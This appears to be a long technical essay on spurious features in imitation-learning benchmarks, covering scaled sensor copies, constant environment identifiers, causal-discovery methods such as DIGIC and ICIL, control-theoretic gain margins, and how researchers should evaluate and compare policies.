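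A feature and its copy can be inseparable even when the copy is inexact. Peters (2014), in *On the Intersection Property of Conditional Independence*, constructs a case where A lies between −2 and −1 or between 1 and 2, and B equals A plus noise of at most 0.3. A third variable is about 10 when B is positive and about 0 when it is negative. A and B always have the same sign, so either one makes the other redundant for predicting the third variable, and the data fit both a graph in which A is its cause and one in which B is. Peters knew of no method that could recover the correct graph from such data. This matters for policies with a few discrete actions. For example, if an expert only pushes left or right, two gauges that always indicate the same direction are interchangeable in the recordings, even if their exact readings differ.

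Peters also proves that, for variables with a continuous joint density, the property holds if every combination of values is possible. Adding enough independent noise to either the feature or its copy would therefore break the tie between them, but possibly in favour of the wrong one.

Wang and Wang (2017), in *On the Boundary Between Qualitative and Quantitative Measures of Causal Effects*, make this precise with the Markov boundary, which is a smallest set of inputs that makes all the others redundant for predicting a variable. An exact copy creates two such sets, one with the original and one with the copy. Wang and Wang prove that no measure of the original's causal strength can then meet four reasonable requirements at once:

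- The recorded distribution determines the measure.
- It is zero for a variable outside a unique Markov boundary.
- It is positive for a variable inside a unique boundary. (They set a specific lower bound.)
- It changes continuously with the distribution.

The proof uses two tiny disturbances. Slight noise on the copy leaves only the boundary with the original, so the original's strength must be positive. Slight noise on the original leaves only the boundary with the copy, so its strength must be zero. A continuous measure can't be close to both. (Their noise occasionally replaces a value with a random one, but Gaussian noise has the same effect in the linear example.)

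### Detecting the tie without resolving it

A learner can at least detect a tie between explanations. Wang and Wang's procedure finds one Markov boundary, then removes each member in turn, searches the remaining inputs for a new boundary, and checks whether the new set makes the old one redundant. If it does, more than one explanation fits. In one of their simulations, the response depends on three binary variables, and a fourth is an exact copy of one of them. The procedure performed satisfactorily both with the copy and in the matching case without it.

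Earlier algorithms also tested for this kind of redundancy. *Causal Discovery in Linear Structural Causal Models with Deterministic Relations* (2021) describes one by Lemeire and colleagues that tests whether two variables are "information equivalent", meaning that they are equally good predictors of a third. It adds that such methods can still only narrow the causal structure to a class of graphs that fit the data equally well.

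This kind of redundancy also occurs outside artificial tests. *Causal discovery on vector-valued variables and consistency-guided aggregation* (2025) says that nearly deterministic relations are likely among measurements from neighbouring points on a grid, as in Earth science. Readings from two temperature sensors mounted close together on a robot would probably be related in the same way.

### The singular covariance matrix

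DIGIC looks for conditional independence through the inverse of a covariance matrix, and an exact copy leaves that matrix without an ordinary inverse. For the two inputs of the linear example, the matrix is

[ 1   m ]
[ m   m² ]

The second row of the matrix is m times the first, so its determinant is zero and it has no inverse. Code might handle this by adding a small constant to the diagonal or using a pseudo-inverse. In the resulting inverse, the entries that link the action to the original and to the copy have the ratio 1 to m. At m = 1 they are equal, so no threshold can keep the original and drop the copy. At m = 2 the copy's entry is twice as large, so a threshold between the two would keep the copy and drop the original.

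DIGIC adds the outputs of a neural network to the matrix. These can't supply the missing evidence, because they are functions of the same inputs and actions. Random initial weights or rounding errors could still make the two entries differ, but these differences are as likely to favour the copy as the original feature.

A noiseless linear expert causes the same problem without added inputs. Its action, u = −K·s, is a scaled copy of the state variable s, so the covariance matrix of u and s has no inverse.

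### Other ways of choosing inputs

Another idea is to drop everything the agent can't control. This works for noise and for scenery that moves independently. But if the state follows s′ = A·s + B·u, then a copy c = m·s follows

c′ = A·c + m·B·u

The copy responds to every action, and at m = 2 it responds twice as strongly as the original. A filter that ranks inputs by their response would put the copy first.

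Penalising large weights does not favour the original feature either. If the copy has the same scale as the feature (m = 1), a penalty on the sum of absolute weights is the same whichever version the policy uses. If the copy is twice as large (m = 2), the penalty puts all the weight on the copy, because the copy needs only half the weight to produce the same output.

Standardising the inputs (subtracting each one's training mean and dividing by its training standard deviation) removes even the difference in scale. Every copy with a positive factor is then identical to its original in training, and only the ratio of its test factor to its training factor matters at test time. If the code recomputes these statistics in the test environment, it undoes any positive scaling and makes the test trivial. Recomputing them also uses test data, so the evaluation is no longer zero-shot.

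### The identifier is constant

An environment identifier is a different problem. Because it is constant in training, a learner can flag it by checking for inputs with zero variance. But if the learner keeps it, its weight w is arbitrary, and changing the identifier from d to d′ shifts the output by w(d′ − d), as described earlier. In the linear example, the policy then plays

u = −K·s + w(d′ − d) = −K·(s − w(d′ − d)/K)

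The policy reacts with the correct gain but around the wrong point. With K = 2, w = 0.1 and a change of 1 in the identifier, a policy meant to hold a pole at 0 radians steers it towards 0.05 radians instead, an offset that does not appear during training.

Weight decay, which shrinks all weights slightly at every update, removes the offset if the identifier is 0 in training. It isn't reliable if the identifier is 1, because the identifier's weight can then supply part of a constant that the policy needs. For example, if the policy needs a constant of 0.4, the smallest weights that produce it are 0.2 on the identifier and 0.2 for the policy's own constant term. If the identifier changes to 0, the constant drops to 0.2.

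Normalisation can make the offset much larger. Many normalisers compute

x̂ = (x − mean)/√(variance + ε)

with a small ε to avoid division by zero. A constant identifier becomes exactly 0 in training, so ordinary gradient updates never change its weights. With ε = 10⁻⁸, a later change of 1 in the raw identifier becomes 10,000. Code that also clips inputs to the range from −10 to 10 reduces this to 10, and code that leaves zero-variance inputs unscaled reduces it to 1. With a weight of 0.01, the offset in the action is 100, 0.1 or 0.01. Anyone comparing methods on these tests should therefore check that every method uses the same normaliser.

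Zhang and colleagues prove that a more general version of this problem arises in tasks with linear dynamics and rewards. If a variable has the same value in every training environment, a state description that includes it fits those environments as well as one that omits it. The description that includes it may fail, however, in a new environment where the variable changes. Deleting every constant input avoids this, and is the right choice in tests where the only constant input is an identifier. In other cases, deletion can remove something the task needs, such as a speed limit that never varied during recording.

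### What DIGIC identified

Chen and colleagues report how many of the added inputs DIGIC recognised as spurious in each task.

| Task | Scaled copies identified | Identifier found |
|---|---|---|
| Mountain Car | 0 of 1 | Yes |
| Acrobot | 0 of 3 | Yes |
| Lunar Lander | 0 of 3 | Yes |
| Hopper | 1 of 1 | Yes |
| Ant | 1 of 3 | Yes |
| Half Cheetah | 4 of 5 | Yes |
| Total | 6 of 16 | 6 of 6 |

In the text, Chen and colleagues name only Hopper and Half Cheetah as tasks where DIGIC recognised scaled copies, but their table also lists one of three for Ant. They conclude that DIGIC distinguishes most of the features. It did so for 12 of the 22 added inputs, but six of those were identifiers, which a check for zero variance would also have found.

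They attribute the missed copies to strong correlation with the causal features, which makes the copies harder to identify. If the copies are exact, however, data from one environment contain nothing that could distinguish them from the originals. In that case, the method may have achieved its six successes by breaking ties at random, or because the code treated a copy and its original slightly differently, for instance by clipping only one of them.

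The table also omits how many original variables DIGIC dropped, which is needed to judge those successes. A method that kept one member of each pair at random would identify 8 of the 16 copies on average, more than DIGIC did, but it would drop the original in the other 8 pairs.

DIGIC generally had higher returns than behaviour cloning in the shifted environments, including on three tasks where it removed none of the copies. The most likely reason is that DIGIC removed the identifier, which eliminates the hidden offset that behaviour cloning keeps. DIGIC may also have dropped some of the original variables, or benefited from a mask that changed during training. In the robot experiment with distractor cubes, Chen, Zhang and colleagues found that training with random masks raised the success rate considerably, even without a search for causes.

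The copies may also do little harm in some tasks. If Lunar Lander's three copies are the same ones that Bica and colleagues used, two of them indicate whether each leg is touching the ground. Both are 0 throughout the flight, whatever the scaling factor, so a policy could depend on them and still fly normally until it lands.

All of this is inference. A simple control would be to delete the identifier and train ordinary behaviour cloning on everything else. If the cloned policy's returns matched DIGIC's on Mountain Car, Acrobot and Lunar Lander, causal discovery would have only found a constant on those tasks.

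### What would break the tie

The most direct solution is to intervene on the copy by covering the second gauge so that it reads 0, then recording the expert again. The expert still plays −K·s, but the policy's output reduces to −a·s, so a single noiseless demonstration is enough to show that a = K.

Covering the gauge is the same as setting m = 0, so it also counts as a second factor. Dividing one environment's recordings into groups, as ZIN does, can't replace it if the factor is the same in every group. When the original is noisy, the choice of training factors matters a great deal. For a linear policy that doesn't use the identifier, the best weight on the original is

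a = K·q/(q + v), where q = Var(m)/E[m²]

with the variance and the mean taken over the training factors. Factors 1 and 2 give q = 0.1. Factors 1 and 1.1 give only about 0.002, and with v = 0.01 the policy's gain at m = 3 is still 2.5K. Factors 1 and −1 give q = 1, and the best weight on the copy is then exactly zero, however noisy the original is. Two well-chosen environments can therefore be worth more than many similar ones.

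Noise in the original gauge can distinguish it from its scaled copy in a single environment if the expert acted on the noisy reading. The expert's actions are then −K·(s + noise), and the original predicts them better because the clean copy doesn't contain the noise. If the expert acted on the true state s instead, the same noise makes the copy the better predictor. Interpreting the data therefore requires knowing whether the noise was in the expert's reading or only in the recorded observations.

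Otherwise, someone has to supply knowledge about the inputs. An engineer may know which channels come directly from sensors and which ones software added later. Physics can also help identify a rescaled copy. If the cart's position changes by 0.3 metres in a second, a velocity input that averages 0.6 over that second can't be in the same units, so it must be the copy, scaled by a factor of 2. However, the expert might still have been using the copy, and if the factor is 1, even this check can't distinguish the two inputs.

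## What a score on these tests shows

A policy that splits its weight between a feature and its scaled copy is exactly right only at the scaling factor used in training, but it may still succeed at other factors. Its return depends on which inputs it uses, the test factor, and how much error the task tolerates.

### Gain margin

Control engineers describe this tolerance by the gain margin, which is the range of numbers by which one can multiply a controller's output without making the system unstable. Suppose a state variable s follows

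ds/dt = a·s + u

with a above zero, so that s grows when nobody acts. An expert who minimises the total of q·s² + r·u² over time plays u = −K·s, where

K = a + √(a² + q/r)

A policy with g times the expert's gain K brings s back to zero whenever g·K exceeds a. The square root in K is always larger than a, so K is more than 2a. Half the expert's gain is therefore enough, and g has no upper limit.

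The same limits hold for linear-quadratic problems with many state variables. *Synthesis of State Feedback Control Laws with a Specified Gain and Phase Margin* (Molander and Willems) traces this robustness to an inequality that Kalman proved. *Gain and phase margin for multiloop LQG regulators* (Safonov and Athans, 1977) showed that controllers with several feedback loops are robust too. *Guaranteed Robustness Properties of Multivariable, Nonlinear, Stochastic Optimal Regulators* (Tsitsiklis and Athans, 1983) states that the system is guaranteed to remain stable when the gain is multiplied by any factor above one half.

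They also extend it to non-linear systems in which the action enters linearly, as the force on a cart does, if the cost of acting is quadratic and some technical conditions hold. If that cost is a fourth power instead, their formula guarantees stability only above three quarters of the gain. All these results require exact measurements of every state variable.

### The same policy at different factors

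The equal-weight policy from the previous section has gain K(1 + m)/2, so g = (1 + m)/2. Zhang and colleagues used m = 3, which gives g = 2, well inside the guarantee. The guarantee no longer covers the policy when m is below zero, as it is for half the draws from U(−1, 1), the range Bica and colleagues used.

Leaving the guarantee doesn't always mean failure. For a starting state s₀, a stable policy has a total cost of

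s₀²·(q + r·g²·K²) / (2·(g·K − a))

The table uses a = 1, q = 3 and r = 1, which give K = 3. It shows each policy's cost as a multiple of the expert's.

| Test factor | Original only | Equal weights | Copy only |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1 | 1.30 | 1.75 |
| 2 | 1 | 1.11 | 1.30 |
| 1 (training) | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 1.08 | 1.75 |
| 0 | 1 | 1.75 | Unstable |
| −0.25 | 1 | 5.69 | Unstable |
| −0.5 | 1 | Unstable | Unstable |

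At factor 3, even the policy that completely ignores the original keeps the state under control, but at factor −0.5, both policies that use the copy fail. The same policy could therefore score well at factor 3 and badly on U(−1, 1), so scores from the two designs aren't comparable.

The score also depends on the task. In this example, the equal-weight policy fails on a share a/K of draws from U(−1, 1). That share is 48% with q/r = 0.21, where the expert pushes only a little harder than necessary, 33% with q/r = 3, and 9% with q/r = 99. The policy splits its weight equally between original and copy in all three cases.

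A policy can also make errors that don't lower its reward. In Gym's CartPole, a policy earns 1 for each step the pole stays up, and Bica and colleagues' expert always reaches the maximum of 500. A policy that lets the pole wobble but never drops it also scores 500, so the return would not show a difference like the one between 1 and 1.75 in the table.

### Where the example stops applying

The calculation assumes that every state variable has a copy and that all the copies share one factor. Zhang and colleagues copied only the pole's angular velocity. For a pole on its own, with small angle θ and

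θ″ = c·θ − u, u = k₁·θ + k₂·θ′

the system is stable if k₁ is above c and k₂ is above zero. If only the angular velocity has a copy, the equal-weight policy changes k₂ to k₂(1 + m)/2. That is positive for every m above −1, so the pole stays up at every draw from U(−1, 1), though it may swing for a long time. If only the angle has a copy, the policy fails once k₁(1 + m)/2 drops below c.

Limits on the action also change the result. When a policy can only push left or right, only the sign of its signal matters. If every variable had a copy multiplied by the same factor m, the equal-weight policy would choose correctly whenever m was above −1, and the copy-only policy would choose wrongly whenever m was negative. In CartPole, only three of the four variables have copies, so changing m also changes how much the cart's position counts relative to the other variables. When the force is continuous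 but limited, no push can recover the pole from some angles, so an error that is recoverable in the linear model may make the pole fall.

Simulated controllers also act at intervals, so too much gain can be as harmful as too little. In the earlier example, s′ = 1.1·s + u, doubling the gain of an expert that reaches zero in one step makes the system unstable. An expert that only halves the state at each step has a gain of 0.6, and the system stays stable if that gain is increased by any factor below 3.5. At factor 3, the equal-weight clone of the first expert would fail, but the clone of the second would not. Short time steps bring a simulator closer to the continuous case.

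The guarantee doesn't hold when a controller has to estimate the state from noisy measurements. In some simple systems, even an optimal design then becomes unstable after a tiny change in gain. This applies to the version of the cart-pole test in which the original environment is noisy.

The example therefore can't predict a particular experiment's result. Zhang and colleagues found a large drop at factor 3 for ordinary soft actor-critic, even without noise, although the linear model would tolerate that factor. Too much gain on the angular velocity may not be the main cause of the drop. The identifier changed at the same time, and the task included swinging the pole up from below, where a linear model around the upright position doesn't apply.

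### Rescaled sensors

Multiplying all of a linear policy's readings by k multiplies its gain by k. In continuous time, an optimal linear policy is therefore guaranteed to stay stable when its readings double, even if it wasn't designed to handle rescaling. So a method that does nothing about rescaling could easily pass a test with k = 2. Factors well below one half are harder tests, as are large factors when the controller acts at long intervals.

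Random scaling in training can reduce a policy's tolerance for weak readings. In the earlier example, training with factors drawn from U(0, 2) produced a policy that pushes at 0.75 times the correct strength. This policy leaves the guaranteed range when the sensor's factor falls below two thirds, whereas a policy trained without scaling stays inside it down to one half.

Reversing a sensor's sign is a harder test than reversing a copy of its reading, because no correct reading remains. The same reading requires opposite pushes depending on the sign, so a policy without memory can't be right for both signs. In the scaled-copy test, a low score after a sign change is therefore evidence of a bad choice of inputs, but in the rescaling test it may only mean that the policy has no memory.

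### What an average over random factors hides

Drawing the test factor at random keeps the score from depending on one convenient value. If the factors in deployment follow U(−1, 1), the average return is the right estimate of expected performance. But the average doesn't show where the policy fails. Suppose the equal-weight policy scores 1 whenever it is stable and 0 otherwise, with a/K = 1/3. Its expected score is 0.67, the same as that of a policy that scores 0.67 at every factor.

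The average also depends on which factors are drawn. Over ten draws, the average score of this one fixed policy has a standard deviation of about 0.15. Bica and colleagues used 10 runs, each with new factors, so their standard errors combine differences between trained policies with differences between test environments. If all the methods in a run faced the same factors, as their description suggests, comparing the methods within each run would remove much of the variation caused by the test environments.

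Several copies make the average harder to interpret. If the experimenter draws a separate factor for each of three copies, all three keep their training sign in only one draw out of eight. The other seven draws reverse one, two or three copies, and the effects of these reversals may differ greatly.

A curve of return against factor is more informative. The experimenter trains the policy once and runs it at factors of, say, −1, −0.5, 0, 0.5, 1, 2 and 3. A policy that ignores the copy produces a flat line. A line that falls only on the left indicates that the policy tolerates extra gain but not a reversal, and one that falls on both sides suggests that the task has little tolerance. The point at zero shows how the policy performs when the copy contains no information. With 300 episodes per factor, as in Bica and colleagues' evaluation, the curve takes 2,100 episodes.

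With several copies, the experimenter can vary one at a time to find the harmful ones. The experimenter can then add some draws that vary several copies together, because errors from two copies may cancel when both have the same factor.

### Controls for a low or a high score

The most useful comparison is with a policy trained on the original variables alone. The shift doesn't affect this policy, so its return measures how well the learner can imitate the expert without distracting inputs. If this policy reaches 0.8 and a method trained with the added inputs reaches 0.75 at every factor, most of that method's gap to the expert is ordinary imitation error.

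Bica and colleagues ran a related check on CartPole, testing plain behaviour cloning and ICIL for 300 new episodes in one of the training environments as well as in the test environment. The cloned policy did well in the training environment and badly in the test environment, so its low test score wasn't due to poor imitation. They reasonably attribute the drop to the spurious correlations, but the copies and the identifier both changed between the two environments, so the comparison doesn't show which caused it.

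Changing them separately would answer that question:

| Copies | Identifier | What a low return suggests |
|---|---|---|
| Training factor | Training value | Poor imitation |
| New factor | Training value | Reliance on the copies |
| Training factor | New value | A hidden offset from the identifier |
| New factor | New value | Either of these, or the two combined |

Swapping the labels is another good test for a policy trained in two environments. The experimenter runs the policy at factor 1 with the label used for factor 2. The policy saw both values in training, but a network that learned to halve the copies under that label will now halve them when it shouldn't. A policy that uses neither the copies nor the label will be unaffected.

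At least one test factor should have the opposite sign from the training factor. A factor with the same sign changes only how strongly the copy contributes, and the policy may still perform the task well despite that change.

Researchers can also measure a policy's sensitivity directly, without running it. They take recorded states, change the copy's factor from m to m′ while leaving everything else alone, and average the change in the action:

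D = E| π(s, m′·s, d) − π(s, m·s, d) | / |m′ − m|

For the linear policy, D is |b| times the average size of s, so it is zero only if the policy ignores the copy. Policies that choose between discrete actions need a finer measure, such as the change in each action's probability, because these probabilities can change while the chosen action stays the same.

The same calculation works for the identifier and for each original variable. It can show, for example, that a policy with a perfect return at factor 3 takes half its signal from the copy. It would also have been possible on the intensive care records, where nobody could run a policy. But the recorded states come from the expert's runs, and D doesn't measure how errors build up once the policy leaves those states, so it can only supplement the return.

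### Choosing a checkpoint or a setting

Training produces many candidate policies, because researchers save checkpoints and try several settings and random seeds. If they choose among them by return in the shifted environment, they are selecting the policy with test data, and the evaluation is no longer zero-shot.

*In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, 2020) argued that a domain generalisation method is incomplete without a rule for model selection. It also found that, in image classification, carefully tuned ordinary training did about as well as the specialised methods of the time.

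Part of the harm is statistical. If 20 checkpoints are equally good and their measured returns vary independently with a standard deviation of 0.1, the highest-scoring one will look about 0.19 better than it is, on average. Neighbouring checkpoints usually resemble each other, which makes the effect smaller.

Selecting seeds or checkpoints by test return leaks information about the test environments, and the leak is more serious when observations include a scaled copy of a signal. Recordings made at one scaling factor can't distinguish a policy that uses only the original signal from one that splits its weight between the original and the copy, but a few test episodes at a factor of −0.5 can. Selection by test return can therefore supply the evidence that the single training environment lacked, even if no gradient step uses test data.

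Bica and colleagues trained for a fixed 10,000 iterations, so they didn't have to choose a checkpoint. They used the same policy network for all methods where possible and otherwise kept the settings from the baselines' original code. They don't say how they chose ICIL's own settings or what penalty weight they used in the IRMv1 baselines. If they didn't tune that weight, IRMv1's poor results may be partly due to a bad value.

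Chen and colleagues evaluated checkpoints from successive epochs in both the original and the shifted environment and plotted all the results. This is more open than reporting only the best checkpoint, because readers can compare methods at the same epoch. However, the main text gives no rule for choosing which policy to deploy, and readers who compare the peaks of the curves are using the test environment to select checkpoints.

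When training stops can affect the test return even if nobody uses test returns for selection. In the linear example with two training factors, gradient descent corrects the overall gain quickly but moves weight away from the copy slowly, so the test return can keep improving long after the training return has levelled off. Zhang and colleagues used a learning rate of 10⁻⁵ for both the policy and the value estimates, which is so low that the gap they measured for soft actor-critic may depend on how long they trained it.

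A fair rule for choosing which policy to test must use only information available before deployment. Researchers can fix the length of training in advance, or choose the policy by its prediction error on held-out demonstrations from the training environment. Held-out error can detect ordinary overfitting, but it can't distinguish policies that differ only in their use of an exact copy. A validation environment with its own factor could distinguish them, but the learner would then have access to two environments, so the result wouldn't be single-domain.

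### Intervals from ten runs

All three papers report results from 10 runs, but their error bars show different quantities. Zhang and colleagues shade one standard error, Bica and colleagues plot standard errors for the Gym tasks, and Chen and colleagues plot standard deviations. With 10 runs, the standard deviation is 3.2 times the standard error, so a band of a given width represents about a third as much uncertainty about the mean in Chen and colleagues' plots as in the standard-error plots. A 95% confidence interval for the mean extends about 2.3 standard errors to each side.

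Running more episodes gives a more precise average for the policies tested, but it doesn't add independent results from the training procedure. A thousand episodes from ten trained policies still provide only ten such results. *DIGIC* doesn't make clear whether each of its ten trials used a newly trained policy or evaluated the same one again. If the trials all used the same policy, the error bands would leave out the variation between training runs.

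In *Deep Reinforcement Learning at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice* (2021), Agarwal and colleagues argue that papers with few runs should report confidence intervals instead of single averages. They recommend computing the intervals by bootstrapping, which means repeatedly resampling the runs and recomputing the score. They also recommend performance profiles, which plot the share of runs that score above each threshold.

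Profiles suit these tests because a policy often either balances the pole or drops it. An average of 0.7 may come from seven successes and three complete failures, and a profile would show both groups. If each run counts as a pass or a fail, the 95% confidence interval for the true pass rate runs from 35% to 93% after seven passes in ten runs, and it still extends down to 69% after ten passes in ten.

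The interquartile mean, which the same paper recommends as a robust average, is a poor choice when the runs use different factors, because it leaves out the worst quarter of the results. A policy that fails on two factors out of ten and scores perfectly on the other eight would have an interquartile mean of 1, even though those two failures may be the ones the test was meant to find.

A confidence interval also covers only what the experimenter varied. Zhang and colleagues always tested at factor 3, so more seeds would narrow the interval for that factor but would not show how the policy performs at factor −1. In Bica and colleagues' intensive care experiment, ICIL's accuracy of 0.855 has a standard deviation of 0.003 over 10 runs, and its lead over the other methods is clearly more than noise. But the probability that the artificial features matched the doctors' decisions was always the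 same at test, so the interval doesn't cover other probabilities.

### What the tests leave out

In every scaled-copy test, the inputs still include the correct value. In deployment, however, a sensor can fail, drift or become noisier, leaving the policy with worse information. A redundant copy may then be useful. For example, an aircraft with two airspeed gauges is safer than one with a single gauge, but a controller that had learned to ignore the second gauge would lose that benefit.

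The dynamics also stay the same in these tests. A policy that uses only the original variables may still fail with a heavier pole or a slower motor, and its score would not show this. When both the sensors and the dynamics change, the errors they cause may add up or partly cancel.

The tests also omit learned image features. A scaled copy has its own position in a list, so a mask can remove it. Success at this is weak evidence that the same method can separate the pole from the wall behind it in a camera image.

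More general robustness suites cover some of these gaps. *Robust Gymnasium* (2025), for example, can disturb observations, actions, rewards and the environment. Its observation disturbances alter the readings a policy already has, typically with random or adversarial noise. They don't add a redundant input whose relation to the state then changes, so they test a different weakness.

The two kinds of test can rank policies in opposite orders. Suppose an observation contains a feature and a copy of it scaled by a factor of 1, and a test suite adds independent noise of equal variance to each. The equal-weight policy averages the two readings, so the noise adds half as much variance to its action as it does to the action of a policy that uses only the original. The equal-weight policy would do better in the noise test but worse when the copy's factor changed.

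### The case for simple tests

One argument for these tests is that the experimenter knows the correct answer, which is rarely the case with camera images or hospital records. Chen and colleagues could therefore tell that DIGIC had missed all the copies in three of six tasks, which their return curves alone would not have shown.

The tests also need little computing power. Bica and colleagues used networks with two hidden layers of 64 units for the tasks with numerical observations, and ran their experiments on a machine with one graphics card. A laboratory with few resources can repeat such an experiment with many seeds and factors, and run every control described above. That is much harder with a physical robot, or with a benchmark that takes days of training per policy.

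A failure is also easy to interpret if the experimenter changes one input at a time. If a policy drops the pole after a single copy has changed sign, it must have been relying on that copy, because the physics and the original readings are unchanged. A failure after a robot has moved to a new room is harder to explain, since the lighting, the floor or the camera's position may have caused it.
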